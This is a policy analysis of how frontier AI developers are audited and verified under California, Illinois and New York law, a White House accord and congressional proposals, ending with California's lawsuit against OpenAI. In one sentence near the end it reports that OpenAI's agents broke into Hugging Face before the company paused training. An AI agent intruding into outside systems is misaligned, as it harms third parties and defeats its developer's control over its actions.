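Checking a company's conduct is still worthwhile. An auditor who compared Anthropic's promises with its live systems could well have noticed that its weapons filters were off in contractors' chats. Even a company with a good framework can make that kind of mistake, and finding it takes less scientific judgement than assessing a safety case.

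A developer's voluntary promise to produce safety cases would also become enforceable if the developer put it in its framework. For example, if OpenAI committed in its framework to the safety documentation it has proposed for training, an Illinois auditor would have to check that the company produced it, and the attorney general could act if it had not.

But this gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that allows four days of outside testing has broken its framework if it promised 20, but probably not if it promised "appropriate" testing. A developer can also weaken its framework. In New York it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't need anyone's approval.

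### The theory of private verifiers

If legislators wrote detailed tests into law, they would have to amend the law whenever models changed. A government agency could update the tests faster but might struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. Under SB 813, one of the two California laws from September, the state instead decides which private organisations are competent, and those organisations assess developers for a fee.

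In theory, the verifiers compete to test better and faster, while the state withdraws recognition from any that do poor work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, told ISE Magazine in *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that this approach "keeps pace with the technology instead of freezing a single test into law". The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the bill, said that the state chooses the outcomes it wants, such as safety and privacy, and qualified experts verify whether AI systems achieve them.

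If the system is voluntary, developers need a reason to pay for it, such as reassuring customers or getting cheaper insurance. SB 813 originally offered them protection in court, which was more valuable.

### How SB 813 changed

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in February 2025. As introduced, the bill concerned what Plural Policy's *SB 813* calls "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, these private bodies would have certified AI systems, and certification might have protected a developer from liability in lawsuits over harm from a certified model.

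By January 2026 the bill called the private bodies independent verification organizations and placed them under a new state commission (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813*, 2026). The June version gave the commission two sets of standards to write. The minimum set would have covered compliance with state law, and the advanced set would have covered, among other things, whether a system's level of risk was appropriate given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the people it might affect. A verifier applying the advanced standards would have come close to assessing a safety case.

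Business groups objected. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven commissioners could know enough to set standards for fields as different as medicine, finance and cybersecurity. TechNet, a trade association, pointed out that Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar schemes, so developers might face conflicting best practices.

The final act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to California's Government Operations Agency and has no commission or advanced standard. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for recognising verifiers and procedures for suspending them. It must also consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. California will therefore judge whether a verifier is competent to assess risk, but will not set a level of risk that developers must achieve.

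The legal protection shrank too. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can cite the audit in court, but the injured person can still argue that the auditor missed the fault. This is a sensible compromise while evaluators doubt how much their tests reveal about a model's behaviour outside them, since letting a certificate defeat lawsuits would require much more confidence in the tests.

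However, the change gives developers less reason to hire a verifier, and the act states that they don't have to. Its effect may depend on whether customers, insurers or other states start asking for the verifiers' reports.

### Whether verifiers would compete on leniency

One objection to private verifiers is that developers will hire the most lenient one. Suppose a developer's safety work is poor, and each of five verifiers has an independent 20% chance of approving it anyway. The developer would have a 20% chance of approval if the state assigned one verifier at random, but a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) if it could quietly try all five and publish only a favourable report. Verifiers known to be strict would also lose business, so the 20% chance would probably rise over time.

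The Gujarat experiment supports this objection. When factories chose and paid their auditors, the auditors falsely reported many readings as compliant. Delegated aircraft certification illustrates a different risk, that the government may not know enough to supervise the people it relies on.

SB 813 partly addresses the problem by requiring the agency, when it sets its criteria, to consider whether a verifier manages its conflicts of interest and has no "operational or management dependence" on the developer. The EU's Code uses nearly the same phrase but also rules out financial dependence. SB 813 allows fees at market rates and forbids only those that depend on the result. An evaluator could therefore earn most of its income from one developer, unless the agency decided that this counted as a conflict.

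The agency can prepare to suspend verifiers for misleading reports, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity, but it may have trouble detecting these problems. Each verifier must report annually on its methods, governance and sources of funding, but does not have to submit its assessments of developers. The agency could therefore miss a lenient verifier that describes excellent methods and applies them badly.

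The agency could ask for a random sample of assessments and pay another verifier to repeat them, much as the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat. It could also require verifiers to disclose every assessment that a developer started and then cancelled. That would make it harder for a developer to try five verifiers and hide four of the results.

Removing the liability protection may have reduced the danger that developers would pay for lenient verification. A developer will pay a lot for a lenient verifier if the certificate carries great weight in court, but a report from a verifier with a poor reputation may not be worth buying if it is only one piece of evidence.

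### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 regulates the auditors more closely. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the state before they sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that companies need in order to comply with California's AI laws. The text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires auditors to publish their procedures, though they can redact trade secrets. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do so.

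Registered auditors may not have a financial, business or employment interest that could reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. A reasonable fee does not count as such an interest. Auditors also may not audit systems they helped to design or operate. A firm that helped to correct a developer's training run, as Goodfire will at OpenAI, could not later audit that work under such a rule. Anyone who was responsible for a matter as an employee of the company must wait 12 months before joining an audit of it.

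The rule about later jobs is weaker. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, but the act does not stop them from accepting one the day after it ends. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months. Legislators may have worried that a waiting period would deter people from joining a profession that hardly exists yet.

Licensed accountants can follow their own professional rules instead of these, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This uses an experienced disciplinary body. It also means two auditors doing the same work could answer to different bodies under different rules.

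The audit report must list any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received and, where appropriate, suggest remedies for each failing. But the act requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company, which could keep it private even if it had denied the auditor access to half its records.

Neither AB 1405 nor SB 53 requires anyone to have an audit. AB 1405 may first be used under laws on other subjects. SB 1119, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots, calls for independent audits, and the legislature had passed it by early September.

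### What the companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the heads of major AI companies, and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. NPR reports that they also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The Associated Press article "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026) lists two further promises, internal controls and a board committee.

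A board committee could be useful if it received the auditor's report directly, because the executives who chose the auditor could not soften a bad finding first. INPO had to bypass Philadelphia Electric's managers and report to the board itself.

The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to "'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps..." (NDTV Profit, September 2026). A company can choose a friendly auditor or give an auditor only four days with a model, and no official can fine the company for doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

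State law may give the Accord some indirect force. From January 2027, New York can fine a large developer for a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company announced that an independent auditor had examined its safeguards when the auditor had seen only a slide presentation, the attorney general might have a case. A company that openly abandoned its promise would face less legal risk, because it would not have misled anyone about its current practice.

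### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. CAISI, the federal institute that now tests models by agreement, would license the verifiers, read their findings and refer violations to the attorney general. It could also suspend or revoke a verifier's licence.

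This would go well beyond the Illinois law, because verifiers would assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, as well as whether it had followed them. They would have the right to see unredacted documents and interview staff. CAISI would see every verifier's findings, so it could notice if one approved every developer, though developers would still choose which verifier to hire.

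Anthropic went further in its own proposals that month. Dario Amodei wanted qualified outsiders to test the largest models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed. He based the idea on the Federal Aviation Administration, despite that agency's trouble with the 737 MAX.

Anthropic's accompanying framework comes closest of these proposals to requiring an outside review of a safety case. An evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish an opinion on its reasoning, its redactions and its overall estimate of each risk. Evaluators would generally be free to publish what they liked, as long as they protected confidential information. Four months later, Anthropic still required SecureBio to get its approval before publishing. Anthropic could apply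 its proposed rule to every evaluator it works with, without waiting for Congress. The framework also suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer.

OpenAI prefers federal rules as well. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argues that Congress could set consistent standards for evaluators' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Until then, the company supports state legislation, including SB 813 and AB 1405, and admits that it had not endorsed some of these bills before. Lehane hopes that similar state laws will become a national minimum that Congress can later adopt. That would help developers that worry about conflicting state rules, but a minimum based on the present laws would require no safety case and, outside Illinois, no audit.

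When Lehane wrote in September, several proposals were still taking shape, and he urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

### What verification in California would need

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 others, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. The law leaves developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

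So far California has trusted developers much more than it has checked their work. Officials learn from the disclosures about the tests that developers chose to run, and SB 53 gives no outside evaluator a right to repeat them. The report accepts that SB 53 should not be the last law on AI safety. It calls on California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI systems will fully automate AI research.

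Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues also stress early decisions about which companies the rules cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports. Of these, the level of detail matters most for evaluators. An auditor can check whether a developer kept to a framework that states which tests it will run and which results would delay a release, but has little to check if the framework promises only to take risks seriously.

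Finding enough evaluators will be difficult. Freedman told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Illinois requires audits that follow generally accepted standards, but a group of trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures. The associations were arguing against a bill, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but nobody has yet settled what a good audit of a frontier developer contains. Illinois has until 2028 to work this out, and the first auditors will largely have to decide for themselves.

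The report's disclosures about its contributors show how small the field is. One author worked at Transluce, which OpenAI has since chosen as an assessor. Another moved to Anthropic after finishing his part, a third went to California's emergency services office, and a member of the advisory group joined OpenAI. If California wants verifiers with no ties to developers, it will need to train new people as well as vet existing ones.

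### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over its safety practices in November 2026, more than a year before the agency has to publish its criteria for the state's verifiers.

A lawsuit gives the state powers that most evaluators lack. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its employees answer questions under oath, even if the company's agreements with outside assessors don't allow that access. But lawsuits usually begin after the conduct or harm has occurred, and they can take years. The burden of proof also generally moves from the developer to the state.

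Two months earlier, Lehane had defended OpenAI's approach to safety. He wrote that the company had strengthened its monitoring, isolated its research systems more securely and added a mandatory alignment test before wider internal use. He also promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system it could not adequately safeguard, and said it had done so before. The company had paused training that summer, but only after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

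OpenAI probably cannot use SB 813's rule on audits in its defence, because California has not yet identified the standards those audits must follow. A safety case written before the events in dispute could help either side, because it would show which dangers OpenAI had considered, what evidence it had and who had objected. Without one, the court would have to reconstruct the company's reasons from old messages and the memories of people now represented by lawyers.
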